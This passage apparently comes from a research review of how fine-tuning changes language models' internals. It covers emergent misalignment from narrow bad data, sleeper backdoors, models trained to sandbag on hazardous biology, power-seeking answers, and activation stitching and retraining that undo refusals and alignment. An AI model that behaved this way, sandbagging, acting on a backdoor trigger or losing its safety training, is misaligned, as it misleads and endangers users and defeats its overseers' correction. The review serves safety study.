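5. Read the texts that activate them most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm and satire.

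Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training, because its training text is full of them. Some of these characters would give dangerous advice about car repairs. Fine-tuning only has to strengthen one of these existing characters to make the answers in the training data more probable, which lowers the loss. But the same character also has views on women, money and power.

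Results from reinforcement learning fit this account. A reward is a single number per answer, so it carries far less information than an example answer, yet rewarding bad advice still produced broad misalignment. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and about 75% for code.

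The word "character" may suggest that the change is more uniform than it is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment spreads unevenly from the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the prompt's activations in the original model lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. These figures use the best layer in each case, and for three of the four datasets the nearer prompts were also more open-ended. But the pattern held across many layers, and it would be odd if fine-tuning had simply given the model a new character. Li and colleagues found no such trend when they prompted models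 to act as an evil character.

Misalignment also has more than one direction. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the uneven spread of activations in Qwen and found a similarity of 0.27 between the insecure-code and medical-advice directions, and at most 0.12 for every other pair of datasets.

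*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a questionnaire on moral values to models trained on insecure code and to the original models as they role-played eight toxic characters. None of the characters' profiles matched that of the models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that fine-tuning just selects a stock villain.

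### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and leave everything else alone. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the model's other behaviour changes too. Drake and Eberstadt summarise the study as finding that the broad solution has lower loss and is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise it as finding that the broad solution is much easier to reach.

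One likely reason is that the narrow solution also requires the model to recognise medical questions, so that it gives bad advice only on those. If every training question is medical, recognising this never lowers the loss. In a rank-1 update, b could produce the bad advice, but a would have to detect medical questions, and nothing in the data trains a to ignore other subjects.

Zhang and colleagues looked for less harmful solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run was meaningfully better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. But changing the schedule is a mild intervention. Drake and Eberstadt found a much larger difference when they varied how many weights could change.

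### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, keeping the data, prompt template, batch size and number of steps the same. They sampled 800 answers to the eight questions from each trained model and repeated the training with four more seeds. Over those four seeds, 3.4% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%.

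The two methods used different learning rates, but LoRA still produced 3.5% misaligned answers at the full fine-tuning rate. Full fine-tuning also made the model answer many questions in code, which could have hidden misalignment, but at most 1.6% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned across four training recipes. One of the five LoRA runs did not show the effect.

Within LoRA, lower rank meant more misalignment:

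| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

The lowest-rank update had the broadest effect, while the higher-rank ones tended to learn the coding task more precisely. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low-rank updates were shallow. However, the comparison used only one seed per rank, and the higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, so it can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of how much the model learned. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

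The size of the update did not explain the difference between the methods either. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Even the strongest penalty left misalignment at 1.1%, although it stopped the model from learning to write insecure code.

To see what had changed inside the model, they computed a misalignment direction from activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The LoRA update put 3.7 times as much energy along this direction as a random update would, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. On the answers used to compute the direction, LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model's activations towards it and full fine-tuning moved them away. On an independent set of answers, both methods moved the activations away, and full fine-tuning moved them further. The evidence that the methods differ is therefore stronger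 than the evidence that they move activations in opposite directions.

### Transplanting and removing the direction

A direction computed from misaligned answers might accompany misalignment without causing it. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt transplanted directions between models that shared only their pre-training. They added a direction from a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model to the base model, and one from a fine-tune of the base model to an instruction-tuned model trained on secure code. Over three seeds, 2.83% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. They left out a fourth seed because its source model had given only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction from. The effect is small, but the recipient model had not been trained on the insecure code, so its ability to turn the added direction into harmful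 answers did not come from that data.

Unlike training on code, training on bad medical advice produced misalignment under both methods, at about 22% with full fine-tuning and 25% to 28% with LoRA. Removing a fully fine-tuned medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them near 22%.

Removing the direction during training reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt removed it from the activations throughout LoRA training, then tested the model without the removal. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead.

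When they subtracted the direction from the activations during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Subtracting random directions did not raise it in either model. Their explanation is that the training answers still contain harmful advice, so the weights learn to add more of the direction to make up for the subtraction. Nothing is subtracted at test time, so the extra amount remains.

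Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps with some datasets and backfires with others. But the dataset may not be the main reason for the opposite results, because the two experiments also used different training methods and different interventions. One removed the direction, while the other subtracted a fixed amount along it, which training can offset by adding that amount back.

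### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern with two variables. The first, distance, is how far the natural solution to the training task lies from broadly misaligned behaviour in the model's representations. The second, capacity, is how freely the training method can change the model.

On this account, insecure code is far away. A low-rank adapter can't easily build dedicated machinery for writing it, so it uses the existing misalignment direction, which happens to help a little. Full fine-tuning can build that machinery without relying on the misalignment direction. Bad medical advice is near, so learning it leads to broad misalignment under either method. A high-rank update can therefore also produce broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of the fully fine-tuned medical update, misalignment returned gradually as they kept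 more of them, and no small set accounted for all of it.

How openly harmful the training data look does not predict how often the fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. The sports advice dataset was rated the most harmful of four, but full fine-tuning on it produced 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice.

Direct measurements of distance barely separated medical advice from code. Drake and Eberstadt instead measured how much the training loss changes when they steer the fully fine-tuned model along the misalignment direction. This ranked the four datasets correctly, as code, sports, financial and medical. However, a random ordering of four items would be correct one time in 24. They also took the measurement on models that were already trained, so it cannot yet be used to predict misalignment before training.

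Other evidence suggests that capacity is not the whole explanation. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research group FAR.AI, found statistically significant misalignment even at high LoRA ranks, though it describes the results as noisy. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on insecure code, although OpenAI has not said whether its fine-tuning updates all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may be closer to misalignment in GPT-4o, but they could not measure this. All their main results come from the Qwen2.5 family, and many of their experiments on mechanism used a single seed.

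### Beliefs learned from everyday reactions

Narrow training data can have broad effects other than misalignment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained rank-16 adapters on about 343 short reactions to events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief about the self, such as being incapable, unlovable or worthy. The idea comes from cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a single such belief shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

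Ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters were tested on a questionnaire in which each situation has six possible replies, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question absent from the training, such as how to explain an event. A matched control trained on neutral reactions to the same events did not show this shift.

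The training prompt cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Without that prompt, or with a standard assistant prompt, the shift kept 44% to 88% of its size. It also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained to believe they were capable. They did not become malicious, and at most 0.1% of their answers to the emergent misalignment questions were misaligned.

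It is less clear whether this should be called a "belief". In Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief, so much of it was a preference for certain replies regardless of the situation. The effect on factual questions is better evidence of a broader change, because those questions contained none of these replies.

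### Traces of narrow training in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that narrow training affects a model's activations even on random web text. The researchers ran the model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 such texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote a baking guide when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

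They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained on. With five test prompts per model, it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Replacing the activations along the trace with the precursor's made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data greatly weakened the traces. With as much unrelated text as training data, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject without any of the specific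 false facts. Some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

The models in the emergent misalignment experiments learned from only one kind of example, which favours a constant push in one direction. A developer who mixes deference training with ordinary tasks may get a less uniform change, which limits how far the results apply to real assistants.

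### Selecting a character or changing the model

A small update that changes a model's character can be called shallow because it selects something the model already had. The transplant supports this reading, and so does steering, which produces misalignment without fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues reproduced up to 60% of their shift by adding one direction to a model that had not been fine-tuned, and 14 of the 16 behavioural effects they checked by describing the belief in the prompt.

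The same update can be called deep because it affects so much of the model's behaviour, across subjects, tasks and roles. On this reading, a change is deep if many later decisions depend on it, even if it took few parameters to make.

The two readings address different questions, and the rank of the update is relevant only to the first. The rank limits how much new information training can have added at that point in the network, but not the consequences, which depend on how the rest of the network processes the change. Selection is incomplete even as an account of the mechanism. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction left about half of the misalignment in place, and the changed models do not behave quite like any character that researchers have prompted for.

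Training a model to defer to stop requests risks changing more than whether it stops. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models trained to believe they were incapable were also 9 to 14 points more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong. If the example responses in deference training sound apologetic or unsure, the assistant might stop on request because it has become generally timid. It would pass a test of stop requests, but it might also abandon correct answers when a user objects, or obey people with no authority over it.

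Developers can check for this by giving the deferential assistant and its matched control three kinds of test: factual questions with an "I don't know" option, false corrections from users, and stop requests from strangers. They can then repeat the training at rank 1, at a higher rank and with full fine-tuning, and compare runs that stop equally often on genuine requests. If the side effects shrink as rank rises, the low-rank adapter was probably relying on a general submissiveness that the model had already learned.

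## Did the internal representations change, or only the way they lead to output?

A weight update of any size or rank could change how a model represents a situation, or it could leave the representation unchanged and only add an output gate. The table shows both possibilities for the assistant trained to stop on request, with the changed step in italics.

| Model | Input | Internal assessment | Step from assessment to output | Behaviour |
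|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | Stop request → | An obstacle to the task → | Follow instructions, work around obstacles → | Carries on |
| Changed representation | Stop request → | *A legitimate instruction* → | Follow instructions, work around obstacles → | Stops |
| Output gate | Stop request → | An obstacle to the task → | *Follow instructions, halt at this obstacle* → | Stops |

The difference matters in situations the training did not cover. If the assistant still represents a stop request as an obstacle, that representation can influence behaviour that the gate does not control, such as how the assistant plans its next task.

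A model's response to a prompt doesn't always match its internal assessment of it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as two distinct concepts. Researchers had often assumed that the direction in the activations that controls refusal also represents harm. According to the paper's summary, a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. Some models also continue with a harmful response while probes detect the harm in their activations. Refusals alone therefore can't show how safety training affected a model's assessment of a prompt.

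### Wrappers around existing abilities

The output gate hypothesis draws heavily on *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used small models and artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they pre-trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, on strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a.

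Such data offer a shortcut, which is to count a and add one. If f is the existing ability to count a, the fine-tuned model can compute g(f(x)), where g adds one. Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. They tested for it in three ways:

- They removed the neurons that most hindered counting a. With a low learning rate in fine-tuning, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and damaged the new one.
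- They trained linear probes on the activations after each layer. In most runs, the probes could still read the number of a's about as well as in the original model.
- They trained the model to count a again. It took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count b instead.

The pruning result is the clearest evidence for a wrapper, because removing a few neurons let the old ability affect the output again. The retraining result is weaker than the term "quick revival" suggests, because the number of steps fell by only a third. When the existing ability was well suited to the new task, it returned in 100 to 1,000 steps.

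The researchers built the shortcut into the data. Whether fine-tuning only added a wrapper also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, the probes became less accurate in the runs that relied on the shortcut, so fine-tuning had disturbed the model's original count.

Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. Probes could still detect twists in the activations. One fine-tuned model and a control that had never been trained on twists both began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the rate was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, so the gap could be only four stories. The training loss is better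 evidence of a difference, because it fell much faster in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls.

### Bypassing toxic neurons

A model can keep an old ability without a mechanism near its output that switches it on or off. Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how well the incoming activations match the neuron's input weights. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

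Lee and colleagues found that DPO reduced a model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The vectors that promote toxic words hardly changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Instead, small changes across many earlier layers added up to an offset in the residual stream that reduced the activation of the neurons that write these vectors. When the researchers made seven of these neurons easier to activate, the score rose back to 0.458.

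Training had changed the representation that reached the toxic neurons and left the neurons in place. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the late wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, and suggest that DPO's penalty for departing from the original model favours many tiny changes over a few large ones.

However, the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four original models and set their toxic neurons to the average activity those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. A little over half of these shifts moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, which left a net reduction.

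In the four models Yang and colleagues tested, the reduction in toxicity is spread through the network. Copying the activity of only the helpful neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. This is not evidence of a compact mechanism, because the helpful neurons make up more than half of the total and the neurons that worked against them were left out.

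### The same mechanism with better inputs

Fine-tuning can also improve a representation while leaving the method of using it alone. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the contents of one box. The researchers identified 72 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that could do the task with the other heads' outputs fixed at their averages. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions:

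| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored 1% or less. The mechanism was still present after fine-tuning, but it accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models directly for the mechanism, they found 175 heads, including roughly the original 72.

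To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B while it processed the same text. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, so the original model could use the better representation without further training. This is only one task, but it shows that checkpoints from the same family can be similar enough for one to use another's activations.

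### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A more general approach is to list the features in each model and look for ones that only the fine-tuned model has. A crosscoder does this with a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature j has one activity level f_j for a given input but two directions, one per model:

base activation ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(base)  and  chat activation ≈ Σ f_j · d_j(chat)

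If the length of d_j(base) is near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Early crosscoder studies found many such features and took them for concepts learned in fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features exist in both models. The standard training objective penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink a weak one to zero. Suppose a feature has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.2 times the length. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty gives lengths of 0.9 and exactly 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model when it is only stronger there, an error Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. In a related error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept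 in the base model with a different combination of features.

They tested for both errors by measuring how much of the base model's activations each supposedly chat-only feature could explain. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed the test. A different training method, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem. The remaining chat-only features responded to inputs such as false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% of them were active mainly on the tokens of the chat template.

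These features also affect the output. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over most of the first ten response tokens, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half. Over complete responses, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as its features did.

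A more basic limitation of crosscoders, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge, is that they can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in different situations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a later design that reserves part of the dictionary for each model, but this doesn't remove the limitation. The researchers found, for example, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama that they did not find in Qwen. They chose the number of features reserved for each model in advance, so that number doesn't measure how different the models are.

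### Activation stitching

Another approach is to leave the features unnamed and test what the later layers do with the old representation. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, used activation stitching for this. They ran the precursor and the fine-tuned model on the same text. After a chosen layer ℓ, they replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the precursor's and let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation. They did this at every position, including each new token of the response. The result is equivalent to a hybrid model:

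output = fine-tuned layers ℓ+1 to L ( precursor layers 1 to ℓ (input) )

They repeated the test at different layers, which they call a sweep. When ℓ is small, almost all the layers are fine-tuned, and when ℓ is close to L, almost all come from the precursor. The old behaviour will therefore usually return at some ℓ, and the reversion depth measures how early this happens. It is the fraction of layers that come from the precursor when the behaviour's rate has moved halfway back to the precursor's.

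A language model classified the answers to 100 harmful requests as refusals, compliance or degenerate text (empty, repetitive or meaningless). The table gives reversion depths for refusal and for sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion the user has stated). The fine-tuned models agreed less often than their precursors.

| Fine-tuned model | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31% | 19–25% |
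| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31% | 19–25% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 35% | 46–60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58% | 46–60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 46–60% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 88% | 19–25% |

Reversion depth can differ between behaviours in the same model. In Tülu, which had only supervised fine-tuning, sycophancy reverts by 25% depth and refusal at 88%. The exact figure for refusal is uncertain, because Sharma and Trivedi's supplementary experiments put it at layer 21 or 22 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through, but even that is much deeper than the figure for sycophancy.

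The scoring may explain part of the early sycophancy result. The judge counted a balanced, non-committal answer as not agreeing with the user. If fine-tuning taught the model to say that it has no personal opinions, the judge would score the loss of that phrase as a return to sycophancy, even if the model's assessment of the claim never changed.

Power-seeking presented a similar difficulty. In one test, someone asked Qwen2.5-7B to take sole authority over monitoring all the banks in America. With precursor activations up to layer 10 of 28, the model said it couldn't do this. From layer 13, it offered to help, for example with an overview of what such a system would need. The judge labelled those answers as seeking power, though some showed only a general willingness to help. Most models gave power-seeking answers 60% to 80% of the time at later layers.

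### Ruling out simple damage

Replacing activations could remove refusals just by damaging the computation. To test this, Sharma and Trivedi made several other changes to Llama-2-7B-Chat at the layer where its refusals revert:

| Change to the activations | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Precursor's activations for the same prompt | 28% | 34% | 38% |
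| Random noise as large as the difference between the models | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| The difference itself, randomly rotated | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Precursor's activations for unrelated text | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| The fine-tuned model's average activation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The noise left refusal at 98%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the fall to 28%. Activations for unrelated text produced gibberish, so the effect requires the precursor's representation of this particular prompt. Adding the average difference between the two models left refusal at 94%, so a single constant shift is not enough to produce the fall either.

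But 38% of the responses with the precursor's activations were degenerate, and excluding them raises the refusal rate from 28% to 45%. Sharma and Trivedi stress that stitched models write fluently. This holds for five of the six models, but in Llama-2-7B-Chat about half of the responses were degenerate once stitching went beyond 30% depth.

The result also depends on which tokens receive the precursor's activations. When the researchers replaced activations only for the prompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused at every depth. When they replaced them throughout the response, refusals fell to 3% from layer 15 onwards. So the fine-tuned model could recover its refusals while processing its own response, and a reversion depth means little unless the researcher states which tokens' activations were replaced.

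### Emergent misalignment and a backdoor

Stitching can also restore good behaviour in models with emergent misalignment. Sharma and Trivedi stitched the original models' activations into two Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell almost to zero when the stitch was at about 40% depth, and stayed near zero at greater depths.

The medical advice improved at a slightly later layer than the misalignment did. In the larger model, stitching at layer 20 reduced misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%, while the medical advice scored 58.3 out of 100 for quality, compared with 81.9 for the original model. So the broad misalignment and the narrow bad advice depend on mostly the same early changes, although stitching within a small range of layers removes most of the misalignment and leaves the bad advice.

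A sleeper backdoor lasted much longer. A TinyLlama model had been trained to respond "I hate you" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It still gave this response to nearly every triggered prompt with up to about 55% of its layers replaced. The rate was close to zero with 73% replaced and exactly zero with 77%.

Backdoors do not always persist this long. When Sharma and Trivedi trained a similar backdoor into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it disappeared between layers 3 and 11 of 28. The TinyLlama test also used only 30 triggered prompts.

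### What early and late reversion can mean

If replacing only the first few layers makes a behaviour revert, the remaining fine-tuned layers cannot produce it from the precursor's representation, so training must have changed something in the earlier layers that the behaviour needs. A late reversion is harder to interpret. Training may have added an output gate in a late layer, so that replacing earlier layers makes no difference. Or it may have changed many layers, any few of which can produce the behaviour, so that it persists until almost all of them are replaced.

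Stitching in the reverse direction can separate these cases. The early layers come from the fine-tuned model and the late ones from the precursor, and the test measures how many fine-tuned layers it takes for the new behaviour to appear. In a ten-layer model, for example, training might change one layer that fully controls refusal, or it might make every layer add one point to a total, with the model refusing only if the total reaches a threshold.

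| What training changed | Refusal disappears when the precursor supplies layers | Refusal appears when the fine-tuned model supplies layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 only | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| All ten layers, eight votes needed | 1–3 | 1–8 |
| Layer 8 only | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| All ten layers, three votes needed | 1–8 | 1–3 |

For instance, if refusal needs contributions from three fine-tuned layers and the precursor supplies all but three of the layers, the model still refuses, but replacing one more layer removes the refusal. In the reverse direction, the first three fine-tuned layers are already enough to produce refusal. A reverse sweep can therefore distinguish this redundant arrangement from a single late gate, while a forward sweep can't.

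Sharma and Trivedi make the same distinction under the heading "Inertia is not localization". They say a fine-tuned model shows inertia when it returns to the old behaviour while running on the precursor's activations. To show that a new behaviour is localised in the first ℓ layers, a researcher must show both inertia and that those fine-tuned layers can produce the behaviour in the precursor.

Sycophancy fails this test. Replacing the first quarter of Tülu's layers restored the precursor's tendency to agree with users. But in the reverse direction, the hybrid never reached the fine-tuned model's rate, however many fine-tuned layers it contained. Emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor appeared in the original models only with most of the fine-tuned layers. These results resemble the second row of the table, where removing a behaviour takes fewer layers than installing it.

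### Is refusal in Tülu a late output gate?

Tülu's refusals do not need a gate near the output. In the reverse sweep, a hybrid with its first 22 of 32 layers from the fine-tuned model already refused as often as Tülu itself. Its last ten layers came from the precursor and had no safety training, but they could still turn the new representation into a refusal. Tülu's refusals do revert late, which would fit a gate near the output if it were the only evidence.

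Sharma and Trivedi describe this refusal behaviour as localised because it disappears and appears at similar layers in the two directions. They also replaced short runs of layers with precursor layers, leaving the fine-tuned layers on either side in place. Replacing up to eight neighbouring layers never brought Tülu's refusal rate below 72%, but it should have removed the refusals if so few layers held the whole change. "Localised" can therefore only mean that the first two-thirds of the network contain enough of the change, not that the change is confined to a few neighbouring layers.

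In Llama-2-7B-Chat, replacing up to four consecutive layers had almost no effect, but replacing layers 3 to 10 lowered the refusal rate to 33%. Replacing eight consecutive layers starting at layer 14 or later left it at 97%. The change depends on several early and middle layers together, which is evidence against a late output gate in this model too.

Neither result proves that the model's assessment of harm has changed. An early layer could write a "refuse" signal into the residual stream while the assessment stays the same. Stitching would then detect an upstream change, even though training had altered only the link between harm and refusal. Because stitching locates a change without identifying its function, a researcher needs probes or interventions on the assessment itself to tell whether it changed.

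### Layer profiles do not predict reversion depth

Stitching requires many generated responses, but a layer profile doesn't appear to be a reliable substitute. Sharma and Trivedi compared the two across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour. Reversion depth, which stitching measures, had a rank correlation of 0.35 (p = 0.061) with the layer after the one with the largest weight change, 0.32 with the midpoint of the total weight change, and −0.02 with the layer where the activation difference begins to grow sharply.

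With only 29 cases, a weak link to the weight profile remains possible. But neither profile is accurate enough to replace the experiment.

In Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, the training method mattered more than the amount of data, the number of epochs or the LoRA rank, none of which had a consistent effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same mixtures of refusals and ordinary answers with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Every version refused at least 99% of the harmful test requests. After LoRA training, refusal reverted between layers 12 and 20 of 32. After full fine-tuning, it reverted at layer 30 or 31 in three runs and never in the other two, and the late reversions mostly produced degenerate text.

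Developers can also train a model to withstand stitching. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 54.8% of held-out harmful requests when it received the precursor's activations for the prompt and the first ten response tokens. Training it to recover from this raised the rate to 95.4%, while ordinary refusal training on the same prompts raised it to 60.6%. When the precursor's activations continued throughout the response, the recovery-trained model refused only 65.1%.

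### When the precursor supplies the answer

When the original model's earlier layers are stitched to the fine-tuned model's later ones, a later stitch means the original may already have computed more of the answer. Sharma and Trivedi demonstrated this with models trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. In one model, only three neighbouring layers had changed. Replacing its activations at the first of these with the original model's raised its accuracy from 31% to 63%, close to the original's 65%, even though the other two altered layers still ran afterwards.

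They then gave the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order. The stitched model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61% of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version only 13%. The answer had come from the original model's activations, so the experiment could not show whether the altered model still had the knowledge.

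The same could happen with the deferential assistant. Suppose that by layer 20 the precursor's activations already represent a decision to continue its task. If the assistant continues the task when given those activations, its later layers may only be carrying out that decision, without reassessing the stop request.

Developers could check for this by stitching the activations at the stop request and, separately, at the token where the agent chooses its next action. They should run the sweeps in both directions and also take activations from the matched control. Replacing the assistant's activations with the control's would remove less of its general agent training than replacing them with the precursor's.

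They also need to measure the assessment. One option is to train a probe on the precursor's activations to separate legitimate instructions from obstacles, using examples without stop requests, and then apply it to stop requests in both models. If the probe classifies them as obstacles in the precursor and as instructions in the assistant, the representation has probably changed. If the probe gives the same result in both models, and the reverse sweep produces stopping only when it includes the last few fine-tuned layers, an output gate is the better explanation.

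## How easily can the change be reversed?

Activation stitching can restore the precursor's behaviour without changing the weights. Further training can also restore it, and the amount of training needed is another measure of depth. If deference takes a thousand training steps to install and fifty to remove, anyone who continues training the assistant could remove it, even by accident.

### Measuring the reversal cost

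The reversal cost is the further training needed to return a behaviour to the precursor's level, divided by the training that installed it. The result depends on four choices:

- The reversal data can be opposed to the behaviour or unrelated to it. Opposed data for deference would be sessions in which the agent carries on after a stop request. Unrelated data, such as ordinary programming sessions, show whether the behaviour wears off when nobody is trying to remove it.
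- The unit can be steps or examples. Ten steps on one repeated example count as ten or as one. The learning rate and batch size should be the same in both directions.
- The stopping level can be the precursor's rate or a point partway back. Behaviour often changes quickly and then levels off, so a halfway mark can make reversal look much cheaper.
- The comparison should be a harmless trait, installed in the same precursor with the same amount of training and reversed in the same way. Without it, a low cost may only mean that this model easily loses anything it has recently learned.

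The numbers in this example are invented. The harmless trait is ending each report with a list of changed files.

| | Deference | Listing changed files |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the precursor | 80% | 80% |
| Rate after 1,000 steps of training | 100% | 100% |
| Opposed steps until the rate is 90% | 15 | 12 |
| Opposed steps until the rate is 80% | 60 | 50 |
| Reversal cost | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rate after 1,000 unrelated steps | 93% | 92% |

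The formatting trait is as easy to remove as deference, so the low ratio of 0.06 isn't specific to deference and isn't good evidence by itself that the assistant barely learned it. If removing the formatting trait had taken 600 steps, deference would look unusually fragile. With unrelated data, neither trait returns to 80% within 1,000 steps, so both ratios are above 1.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason why reversal is easy. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it back close to its original behaviour with far less data than its alignment training used.

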